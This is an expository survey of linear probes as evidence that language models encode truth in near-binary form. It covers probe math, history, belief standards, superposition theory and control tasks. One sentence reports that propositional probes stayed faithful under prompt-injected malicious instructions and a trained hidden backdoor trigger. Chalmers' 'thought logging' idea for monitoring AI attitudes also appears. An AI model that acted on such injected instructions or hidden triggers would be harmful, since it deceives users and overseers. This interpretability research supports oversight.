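# Linear probes as evidence that language models represent propositions in near-binary form

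## Linear probes, propositions and the four claims at issue

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors to find out what information those vectors carry. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defines it as a function that multiplies an internal vector h by weights W and adds a constant b to get a score for each possible label. Truth is a much-studied label in research on language models. Since 2022, several groups have trained probes that separate true statements from false ones, and some make almost no errors on simple factual sentences.

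Such results suggest a stronger reading, in which the model represents propositions in near-binary form, with one internal level for "true" and another for "false". A proposition is the claim a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Paris is in France" and "France contains Paris" express the same proposition. Getting from a successful probe to the stronger reading takes several further steps, which are easier to see once it is clear what a probe measures.

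### From a sentence to a probe

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer combines the current vector with information from earlier positions and adds the result to that vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one token position and one layer is an activation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each activation as a point in a space of d dimensions. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) uses a 40-layer model in which d is 5,120.

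The activation at each position depends only on the text up to and including that position. In "The city of Paris is in France", the activation at "Paris" cannot reflect the word "France", but the activation at the end can reflect the whole sentence, so Bao and colleagues follow earlier work in probing the final position.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built a set of statements from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". "The city of Paris is in France" would get the label 1, because it is true, and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" would get 0. They ran the model on each statement, with no question or instruction attached, and recorded the activation over the closing full stop. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, they took this activation from layer 15. They then fitted the probe on a random 80 per cent of the statements and measured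 its accuracy on the remaining 20 per cent.

They chose the full stop partly because of a preliminary experiment in which they swapped activations between a prompt with a true final statement and a prompt with a false one. Swaps at the end of the statement changed how strongly the model favoured the answer TRUE over FALSE. Over the last word itself, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected only which word it was, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

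For an activation h the probe computes a readout, w·h + b, where the weight vector w has one entry for each of the d dimensions. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then squashes the readout into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b)

A readout of 2 for the Paris sentence gives p = 0.88, which is above 0.5, so the probe labels it "true". A readout of −1 for the Denver sentence gives p = 0.27, so the probe labels it "false". Logistic regression, the usual way of choosing w and b, minimises the sum of −log p over the true statements and −log(1 − p) over the false ones, which penalises confident errors most. With 5,120 weights and a thousand or so statements, some choice of w will separate the statements under almost any labelling, even a random one. Accuracy on the statements used for fitting is therefore almost useless as evidence, and only accuracy on held-out statements counts.

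A difference-in-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, needs no such search. Its direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the mean activation on true statements and μ⁻ the mean on false ones. Marks and Tegmark prefer it because logistic regression can miss the direction they are looking for. Imagine that truth varies along one direction in the activations and some unrelated feature varies along another, and that the two are not perpendicular. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature. The tilt helps classification, but w no longer points along the direction in which truth varies. The difference in means stays on that direction as long as the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements. When the test statements come from the same source as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark put the tilt back in by multiplying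 with the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, and they prove that under idealised conditions the result coincides with logistic regression. Two probes can thus agree on nearly every statement and still pick out different directions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

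### Origins of the method

Linear probes come from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of networks that sort pictures into categories. They compared the probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without influencing it. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error rate fell at almost every step, from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last layer they probed.

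No layer can add information about the label that its input lacked, but Alain and Bengio argued that layers change the form of the information so that a linear classifier can pick it up more easily. The same caution applies to truth probes. Given the facts of geography, the text of the Paris sentence already determines whether it is true, so it is trivial to say that the text contains this information. The finding of interest is that a single weighted sum of an activation's values can recover the answer. Even this finding needs careful interpretation, because Alain and Bengio found that in a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights cut the probes' error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent.

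Probes for truth in language models followed some years later. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) describes a method that uses no truth labels. It pairs the "yes" and "no" versions of each question and searches for a direction along which the two consistently have opposite values. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used supervised training on a set of 6,084 true and false statements covering six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They ran two models of about seven billion parameters on the statements, trained a classifier on the activations for five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71 and 83 per cent, depending on the model.

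That classifier is a standard reference point for linear truth probes, although it was not linear. It was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which can compute combinations of the activations that no weighted sum can. Its success therefore did not show whether truth lies along a single direction. At the best layer of OPT-6.7b, the better-documented of the two models, its accuracy was 81 per cent on statements about cities and 61 per cent on statements about animals. *Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier only on affirmative statements and that it failed on negated ones. Later work with linear classifiers led to the idea of a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

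### Two meanings of "binary propositional feature"

A truth direction is one feature that all statements share. The same component of the model's activation is high after a true statement and low after a false one, whether the statement is about Paris or the atomic number of hydrogen. Marks and Tegmark were looking for such a feature.

The phrase "binary propositional feature" can also mean a separate feature for each proposition, which is on when that proposition holds in the situation the text describes. A story can make "the chest is empty" true without containing that sentence, for example by saying that someone took out the key that was the only thing in the chest. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed for such facts in two early language models, BART and T5, which they had further trained on text-based games. They tested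 one proposition at a time and used three labels, true, false and unknown, because a player may not yet have looked inside the chest. For T5, the probe got every proposition right for 96.9 per cent of the objects and pairs of objects, against 81.8 per cent for a baseline with no language model. It got the entire state of the game right in 53.8 per cent of cases, against 1.8 per cent for the baseline.

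The number of possible propositions is a problem for the view that models have one feature per proposition. Feng and colleagues point out that this number grows exponentially, so no one can train a probe for each proposition. They instead trained probes for single words (names, countries, occupations and foods) and used another part of the activations that marks which words belong together. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", their method detects "Alice" and "Laos", matches the two, and assembles the proposition LivesIn(Alice, Laos). The method can recover this proposition without requiring the model to have a separate feature for it.

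More recent evidence suggests that such features, where they exist, may appear only when a query calls for them. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, then instructions that added, removed or moved objects, and finally the start of a sentence about one box. On CodeLlama-13B, they trained 100 binary probes, one for each possible object, to detect whether that object was in the box in question. Accuracy reached nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Probes for the location of each object among all the boxes stayed below 0.3 on the objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the facts about a box once the query makes them relevant and keeps no running record of all the boxes. A reliable shared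 truth direction would be compatible with the model either keeping such a record or not, so evidence for a shared truth feature is weak evidence about features for individual propositions, and vice versa.

### Two senses of near-binary

"Near-binary" is ambiguous too. It can mean that the feature's values across many statements cluster at two levels, with few in between. It can also mean that the later layers respond as if there were only two levels, however the values are distributed.

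Suppose the readouts on a varied set of statements spread evenly from −3 to 3, but the later layers produce the same effect for every value above zero and the opposite effect for every value below. The code is then near-binary in function but graded in distribution. The reverse is also possible. If the readouts cluster tightly around −3 and 3, but moving one from 3 to 1.5 halves its effect on the output, the code is near-binary in distribution but graded in function. Histograms of readouts are evidence about distribution, but testing function requires experiments that change the activations.

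A binary probe returns one of its two labels whatever the activations look like, so its output doesn't show whether the model represents the feature in binary form. Bao and colleagues define their probes on the supposition that the model already represents a binary feature. Without that supposition, a probe's binary output can be misleading. Latitude, for example, is continuous, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the quantities that researchers have found along linear directions in language models. A probe trained to label cities "northern" or "southern" could do very well on those activations, and its output would still be binary.

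The probability p is not a much better guide. Readouts of 0.5, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.62, 0.73 and 0.88. Multiplying w and b by ten changes no verdicts, but the probabilities become 0.993, 0.99995 and, to eight decimal places, 1. When a straight boundary separates the training statements perfectly, logistic regression can always lower its penalty by scaling up the weights, unless the researcher adds a term that limits their size. Probabilities near 0 and 1 may therefore come from the fitting procedure, so a test for two levels has to start from the readouts or the activations.

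### Four claims

Someone who reports that "a linear probe detects truth in the model" may be making any of four claims. The weakest is decodability, which means that a probe recovers the label on statements it was not trained on. Lee and colleagues argue that even this claim means little unless one specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. Once those are fixed, the claim is that there are probe weights W and a bias b for which the average error stays below a stated tolerance. Changing the layer or dataset makes it a new claim that needs its own test.

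Specificity is the claim that the probe detects the truth of the proposition and not something correlated with it. Decodability does not guarantee this, because a probe can reach the same accuracy using any feature that tracks the labels closely enough. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, so a probe that detected probable text would have scored well on them. Marks and Tegmark used further datasets to rule out that explanation, but they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

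Another claim is that the code is near-binary, in either of the two senses above. A probe could be perfectly specific to truth and still read a graded code, such as the model's degree of confidence in each statement. It would label true statements about a famous capital and an obscure village "true" even if the model were less confident about the village, so accuracy can be high even when the readouts form one continuous spread.

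Causal use is the claim that the model's later computation depends on the decoded information. Lee and colleagues hold that forming a representation is logically distinct from using it, and that probing alone cannot establish use. Alain and Bengio cautioned early on that training directly pushes only a network's last layer to make the classes linearly separable, so any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. Marks and Tegmark trained two probes on the city statements, one by logistic regression and one by difference in means. The two were about equally accurate on a separate set of Spanish–English translations, but their directions differed in causal effect. Shifting the 13-billion-parameter model's activations on false translations along the difference-in-means direction moved its answers 77 per cent of the way from those it gave for false statements to those it gave for true ones,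 compared with 13 per cent for the logistic-regression direction.

Two clear clusters in the activations would not settle whether the model uses the distinction either, since later layers might not use the direction that separates them. Near-binary in the functional sense means that later layers respond as if there were two levels. That claim implies causal use, so it needs evidence from intervention. But causal use is equally compatible with a graded code.

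## Theoretical arguments: what counts as representing a proposition, and why the code might be near-binary

Philosophers have asked what a probe must find before it makes sense to say that a model represents a proposition as true. Mathematical models of neural networks give some reasons to expect such a representation to have two levels and others to expect it to be graded.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

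The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They are looking for a representation that marks a sentence as true or false, or gives it some level of confidence, and that helps determine the model's output.

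Accuracy means that the decoded values are mostly right on statements about which the model ought to have true beliefs. If the model has degrees of belief, they should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score only if they state their actual probabilities. Herrmann and Levinstein set this standard because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But testing it requires settled facts, on which many other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to verify online.

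Coherence covers the relations between statements. On/off beliefs should be logically consistent, or nearly so, and degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should leave the decoded value unchanged, and the method should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If a linear probe's readout z is meant to give a probability σ(z), the readouts for a statement and its negation must be equal and opposite, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). For example, if "Paris is in France" has a readout of 2 and a probability of 0.88, then "Paris is not in France" should have a readout of −2 and a probability of 0.12.

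A researcher can test coherence without knowing any of the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd. Coherence is a weak standard by itself, because a direction that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be roughly coherent.

Uniformity means that the same decoding scheme works across subjects. If truth lay along one axis for both cities and numbers but pointed in opposite directions, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two schemes. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that researchers would find hard to decode. Marks and Tegmark found that affirmative and negated statements about cities can have different truth directions, which Herrmann and Levinstein see as weak evidence against uniformity.

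Use means that the model draws on the representation in a way appropriate to belief. Use of a belief is harder to test than use of a grammatical feature. If a researcher edits the activation for "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" next instead of "are". Changing a belief has no such fixed effect on what the model says, because honest and deceptive speakers both do better with true beliefs but say different things.

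A direction can meet some of these standards and fail another. Suppose the activation's component along a direction is high when the subject and attribute of a sentence go together, as "Paris" and "capital of France" do, and low when they don't, as with "penguins" and "fly". This direction is accurate on affirmative sentences. It is uniform, because it works for both cities and birds, and the model may use it to predict what comes next. But it fails coherence. In "Paris is not the capital of France", the subject and attribute still go together, so the component stays high even though the sentence is false.

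Herrmann and Levinstein found a failure of this general kind in Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers. When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even though they had trained the classifiers on some other negated sentences.

Herrmann and Levinstein also compare their standards with Harding's 2023 account of how linguistic properties such as grammatical number are represented. By their description, Harding requires that the pattern of activations carry information about the property, that the model use the pattern in the right way to perform its task, and that the pattern be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property. They consider the third criterion redundant for truth, because anything that can mark a claim as true can also mark a false claim as true.

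Misrepresentation affects how to interpret a probe's score. If a model has absorbed a common misconception, a probe that reads the model's beliefs should label the misconception "true", and a researcher who scores the probe against the facts will count that as an error. A perfect score on such statements would suggest that the probe is picking up something other than the model's beliefs.

None of these criteria requires the code to have only two levels. On/off beliefs and degrees of belief can both be coherent, but they differ on long conjunctions. If twenty independent statements each have a degree of belief of 0.9, the laws of probability give their conjunction 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A consistent on/off code that marks all twenty as true must also mark the conjunction as true.

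### Propositional attitudes and degrees of belief

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) treats belief as one part of a wider research programme, which aims to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. These are attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting or supposing that it is hot outside. Finding out which concepts are active in a system is not enough for this, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the full proposition is not enough either, because believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal.

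The central challenge Chalmers poses is "thought logging", or building systems that record an AI system's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. He expects this to be a long-term project on which partial progress is possible. A reliable truth probe could supply part of such a log by recording that the model treats a statement as true, but a complete log would also have to distinguish believing the statement from supposing it for the sake of argument.

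Chalmers gives degrees of belief a prominent place in this programme. He treats credence, or subjective probability, as the numerical counterpart of belief, so someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks there is a one-in-four chance of it. He also suggests that "belief" and "desire" are crude everyday terms that researchers may need to refine. A log with only the entries "true" and "false" would record credences of 0.55 and 0.99 the same way, although they can justify very different actions. This is a reason to want a graded readout, but it does not show that models have graded states.

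Chalmers also separates attitudes that are active at a given moment from those that are merely available, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, he suggests, the weights would encode these standing beliefs and the activations would encode active judgements. A probe on activations can therefore detect only the judgements. A model could store a fact in its weights with any degree of firmness and still produce a two-level signal when a sentence brings the fact up, or it could store the fact in two-level form and produce a graded signal.

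### Composing propositions from words

Chalmers cites Feng and colleagues' propositional probes as existing work on this programme. Each test passage describes the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, so it contains six propositions. A shortened example is "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Feng and colleagues ran the passages through Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

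The word probe for occupations has one direction per occupation, which is the mean activation at layer 20 for that occupation minus the average over all occupations. At each token, the probe computes the dot product of the activation with every direction. It returns the occupation with the highest score, or nothing if no score passes a threshold. On the example passage, the name probe should find "Greg" and "Laura", and the occupation probe should find "nurse" and "physicist".

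The method then has to match each occupation to a name. Feng and Steinhardt had earlier found that linked words, such as "Greg" and "nurse", have similar binding components in their activations. Feng and colleagues located the part of activation space that holds these components and defined a similarity score on it. For each attribute, the method picks the name with the highest score. The type of attribute determines the relation, so matching "nurse" to Greg yields WorksAs(Greg, nurse), while matching a country to him would yield a LivesIn proposition.

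Binding is necessary because word probes alone cannot distinguish the example from "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse." Both passages contain the same names and occupations. A separate probe for each proposition could tell them apart, but 50 names and 50 occupations would require 2,500 such probes, compared with 100 word directions and one shared way of matching them. Relations among three things, with 50 options for each, would require 125,000 separate probes, compared with 150 word directions.

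Feng and colleagues built the probes using only simple template sentences, then tested the probes on versions of the passages that GPT-3.5-turbo had rewritten as short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. They scored the results with the Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions in both the extracted and correct sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Finding five of six correct propositions and adding one wrong one would score 5/7, or 0.71. On the stories and translations, the probes scored within 10 per cent of prompting the model. The extracted propositions were more faithful to the passage than the model's answers in tests with malicious instructions in the prompt, a hidden trigger trained into the model, and gender stereotypes.

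These results are good evidence that the model's activations contain the parts of a proposition and the links between them. They provide little evidence about whether the code has two levels, since here too a threshold makes the output all-or-nothing. The matching procedure also has no step for negation. Given "Greg is not a nurse", it would still produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse), unless the word "not" pushed the score for "nurse" below the threshold. The method recovers something closer to "the passage links Greg with nursing" than to "the model takes it as true that Greg is a nurse".

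### Superposition and the case for two levels

The main theoretical argument for near-binary features starts from a shortage of space. A model with 5,120 dimensions can have at most 5,120 mutually perpendicular directions, but it may need to keep track of far more features. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks deal with this by giving features directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, write the activation as a sum over m features, where m is larger than the number of dimensions d:

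h = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + f_mφ_m

Each φ is a feature's direction, and each f is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The features are assumed to be sparse, meaning that at most a small number s are present at once.

Superposition causes interference. When a probe takes the dot product of h with one feature's direction, other active features contribute too, because their directions are not quite perpendicular to it. For example, suppose three features, A, B and C, share two dimensions, and their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. A readout for A should be 1 when A is present and 0 when it is absent, but B and C each lower it by 0.5 when they are present.

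Thresholding can remove this error. Hänni and colleagues use a function that later layers could compute with two ordinary units:

round(z) = 3 × [ReLU(z − 1/3) − ReLU(z − 2/3)]

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The thresholding function returns 0 for inputs below 1/3 and 1 for inputs above 2/3, and rises steeply in between.

| Features present | Readout for A | After rounding | Correct value |
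|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three on/off features can share two dimensions without error when only one is present at a time, because rounding then restores the correct values. Rounding fails when features occur together, so the argument depends on sparsity.

Real models have many more dimensions, so features interfere less. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√5,120, or 0.014, in magnitude. If 50 other features are present and contribute with random signs, their total interference is typically about 0.014 × √50, or 0.1. Readouts then cluster around 0 and 1 with a spread of about 0.1, so a threshold between 1/3 and 2/3 will nearly always recover the right value. In Hänni and colleagues' theorem on error correction, the interference that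 remains also scales as √(s/d) for s active features in d dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Thresholding can protect on/off features from interference, but it distorts graded ones. Suppose a feature has the value 0.5, and interference moves the readout to 0.4 or 0.6. After thresholding, these become 0.2 and 0.8, so the error has tripled. Values of 0.05 and 0.25 both become 0, so the difference between them is lost.

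Interference also builds up across layers. If each layer doubled an initial error of 0.05, the error would reach 0.8 after four layers, and a feature that should be 0 would round to 1. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate layers that compute logical operations with layers that correct errors. They prove that a network of width d built this way can imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The corrected values go back into superposition, so the values a probe reads from the next layer would still form two noisy clusters rather than exact zeros and ones.

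### What separability leaves open

For their purposes, Hänni and colleagues need a stricter notion of linear representation than the one that probe accuracy tests. Under the usual definition, a feature is linearly represented if some direction gives every positive case a higher readout than every negative case. Readouts of 0.001 and −0.001 would be enough. Their stricter definition requires that, on every input, the readout lies within a small error ε of the correct value:

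|r·h − f| < ε

Here r is the direction used for the readout. With ε = 0.1, every readout must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1.1. This is a precise version of "near-binary in distribution", whereas perfect accuracy shows only that the classes are separable.

The gap between the levels helps later layers compute with the features. Suppose one feature is on when x is positive and another is on when y is positive, where x and y can each take any value from −1 to 1. Both features are on at x = 0.001 and y = 0.5, but only the second is on at x = −0.001 and y = 0.5. These inputs are so close together that a layer with moderate weights cannot output a value near 1 for the first input and near 0 for the second. If both features have well-separated levels, a layer can easily compute a clear "both are on" signal.

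Three ReLU units can compute the smaller of x and y, since min(x, y) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − y). This value is positive exactly when x and y are both positive, so a layer can make "both are on" linearly separable in this example, contrary to the stronger claim by Hänni and colleagues that no layer can. A graded code can therefore support logical operations, so the case for two levels rests on the need to clean up noise. The results of operations on a graded code are also graded and have no gap to protect them from interference.

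Hänni and colleagues' results also give a reason to be cautious about what a successful probe shows. They prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the "and" of every pair of sparse on/off inputs linearly readable. Training has not selected these combinations, and later layers may never use them. They suggest this could explain why probes sometimes recover arbitrary logical combinations of concepts from language models.

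All this is at best suggestive about trained language models. Hänni and colleagues assume on/off features, then show how a network could compute with them efficiently. They cite activation plateaus in GPT-2 small as weak evidence that real networks correct errors. They acknowledge that features with continuous values or more than two values may be common in real networks, and that many features may not be sparse. Most assertions in ordinary text are true, so a "true" feature would be on most of the time and would fit the sparsity assumption less well than a "false" feature.

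### Why prediction might favour a graded code

Training favours a model that keeps track of its confidence. For each token, the model's penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Suppose that in some type of context a claim is true 70 per cent of the time, and that the next word depends on whether it is. A model that assigns probability 0.7 to the "true" continuation has an average penalty of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61. If it assigns 0.99 instead, the average penalty rises to 1.39. Because rounding uncertain claims up to "true" raises the penalty, training pushes the model's output probabilities towards the real frequencies.

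However, a model can produce graded outputs without a graded truth feature. It could hold many on/off features for separate pieces of evidence and add up their effects at the end. It could also hold one near-binary feature for whether a proposition is true and a separate, graded feature for confidence. The penalty does make it unlikely that the model stores only a binary truth value. If the truth direction encodes confidence, readouts should be further from zero for well-known facts than for obscure ones.

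Superposition does not rule out a graded code either. Interference of about 0.1 would make a graded value less precise, but a model could still distinguish 0.3 from 0.8. Which code a model learns would then depend on how much fine distinctions improve its predictions and how hard it is to keep them free of noise.

### A small model that learns a truth direction

Neither argument explains why a model trained only to predict text would develop a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the cause is a pattern in text: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text claims that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that represents this claim as false can assign a higher probability to a later claim that the Earth is flat.

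They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles with labels for whether each event was certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1 per cent of the event mentions were certainly false. The chance that two mentions from the same article were both false was 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected if they were independent. This is weak support, because labels of this type record whether the text presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a strike did not happen would count as containing a "false" event.

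For a cleaner test, they built artificial data. Each example has four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′. Every subject has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check whether y matches x and use the result to decide how confidently to predict the correct attribute for x′. When the number of possible attributes is very large, the benefit of this check equals the binary entropy of ρ, which is 1 bit per example when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

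The paper's simplest model has one attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far, followed by a normalisation step that divides the activation by its length. Attention retrieves the attribute memorised for the subject x and subtracts the attribute y that appeared. It does the same in reverse for the subject. These contributions cancel when y is correct but remain when y is wrong, making the activation longer.

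Normalisation turns this difference in length into a linear signal. In the idealised solution, where all the relevant weights have size 1, a true pair leaves two components of size 1 at token y, one for the token and one for its position. A false pair leaves the same two components plus four of size ½. The squared length is therefore 2 for a true pair and 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3 for a false pair. After division by the length, the position component is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for every true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for every false pair, so a probe with a threshold at 0.65 would separate them perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation no linear probe could separate the two classes at this token.

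After a true pair, the same step divides by a smaller length. This enlarges the evidence for the correct second attribute, so the model predicts that attribute more confidently. After a false pair, the model spreads its probability more widely. The truth signal therefore controls the model's confidence here, which explains why it would develop during training.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained the whole one-layer model, including its token vectors, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. It learned in two phases. In the first 1,000 batches, the model memorised the facts and gave the correct second attribute a probability close to 1 even in false examples. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear probe suddenly began to distinguish true from false contexts. At about the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute a lower probability after a false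 pair. A higher ρ delayed this second phase, which still occurred at ρ = 0.999 but not when every training example was true.

Small transformers trained on paired natural-language statements, one type of fact at a time, went through the same two phases. In the pretrained model Llama 3 8B, false sentences earlier in the prompt lowered the probability of a correct answer, by a factor of about 4.5 in one comparison. This is consistent with the hypothesis about true and false statements occurring together, but it does not show that Llama 3 uses the same mechanism, and Ravfogel and colleagues think it probably doesn't. In their artificial data, truth means only a match with the usual attribute, and there are no negations. The mechanism therefore resembles the invented direction that is high whenever subject and attribute go together, and on its own would fail the coherence standard in the same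 way.

Their theorem predicts linear separability with a margin between the classes, but not two levels in general. The idealised solution has exactly two, 0.71 and 0.58, because in the artificial data every fact is equally easy to memorise and a match is almost conclusive evidence that the example is true. With 512 attributes and ρ = 0.5, an example with a correct first attribute is true with probability 512/513, or 0.998, so a graded code would have hardly any uncertainty to represent.

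The readout can take intermediate values if the model memorises some facts less strongly than others. Suppose the relevant weights for some facts are ½ instead of 1. True pairs still cancel completely and give 0.71. A false pair now leaves four components of size ¼, so the squared length is 2.25 and the readout is 1/1.5, or 0.67. This is much closer to the value for true pairs than 0.58, the readout for a false pair about a well-learned fact. If memorisation strength varied continuously, as it might when a corpus mentions some facts thousands of times and others once, the readouts on false statements would spread out between 0.58 and 0.71.

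## Probe accuracy and the controls it needs

Accuracy on held-out statements is the usual evidence for decodability. Even a score of 97 per cent has to be checked against other explanations for how the probe achieved it. Researchers developed most of the controls for this between 2018 and 2020, in studies of grammar in language models. Those models and the accuracy figures are now out of date, but the reasoning behind the controls also applies to truth probes.

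### Why training accuracy is empty

A linear probe splits activation space with a flat boundary, which in two dimensions is a straight line. Three points that don't all lie on one line can be labelled "true" or "false" in 2³ = 8 ways, and a line can separate the two labels in each case. Four points can be labelled in 16 ways, and a line can separate the labels in at most 14 of them. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions label one pair of opposite corners "true" and the other pair "false".

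The counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 covers any number of dimensions. For N points in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a linear probe can fit perfectly is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The points must be in general position, which in two dimensions means that no three lie on a line. If N is no larger than d + 1, the formula gives 2^N, so a probe can fit every possible labelling. It can still fit exactly half of them when N reaches 2(d + 1).

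Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 283 of 354 statements (80 per cent), using a model with 5,120 dimensions. There are 2²⁸³ ways to label the training statements, or about 10⁸⁵, and the probe can fit any of these labellings. Setting each readout w·h + b to 1 for "true" and −1 for "false" gives 283 equations in 5,121 unknowns, which have a 4,838-dimensional family of solutions whatever the labels are. The probe would therefore score 100 per cent on the training statements even if the researcher tossed a coin for each label. Some labellings would become impossible to fit only with more than 5,121 training statements.

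Real activations are not in perfectly general position, because similar sentences produce similar activations. But a linear probe could still fit every possible labelling of the 283 statements unless their activations lay in a flat subspace of fewer than 282 dimensions.

The other 71 statements are the real test. A probe trained on random labels should get about half of them right, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. It would get 69 right (97 per cent) by luck about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. This calculation fails if the researcher also uses the 71 statements to choose the layer. With random labels and 40 layers that behaved independently, the best layer would score about 63 per cent on average. The researcher therefore needs a separate set of statements for choosing the layer.

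### Control tasks and selectivity

Good held-out accuracy rules out luck, but a probe may have learned the labels from something simpler than the property of interest. For example, many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can learn to recognise "walk" in an activation and label it "verb" without using any information about the sentence's grammar.

To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, invented a second task that a probe can solve only by memorising words. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "walk" might be an adverb in every sentence. They drew the random labels from the same 45 categories as the real ones, in about the same proportions, and trained the same type of probe on both tasks. They call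 the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one selectivity.

The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector reflecting its context. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point advantage on real parts of speech could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

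Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because it can more easily access each word's identity there.

To adapt the method to truth probes, a researcher has to assign the random labels to something that recurs across statements. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the researcher could toss a coin for each country, so that every statement about Vietnam gets the label "true" and every statement about France gets "false". A probe could then do well on new statements by recognising the country. If the researcher instead tossed a coin for each statement, no probe could predict the labels of new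 statements. Control accuracy would be about 50 per cent, and subtracting it would add no information.

High accuracy on this control would show that the probe can memorise countries, but not that memorising them helped it predict the real labels. If each country appears equally often in true and false statements, recognising the country does not help the probe tell true statements from false ones. Selectivity is therefore indirect evidence about where a truth probe's accuracy comes from.

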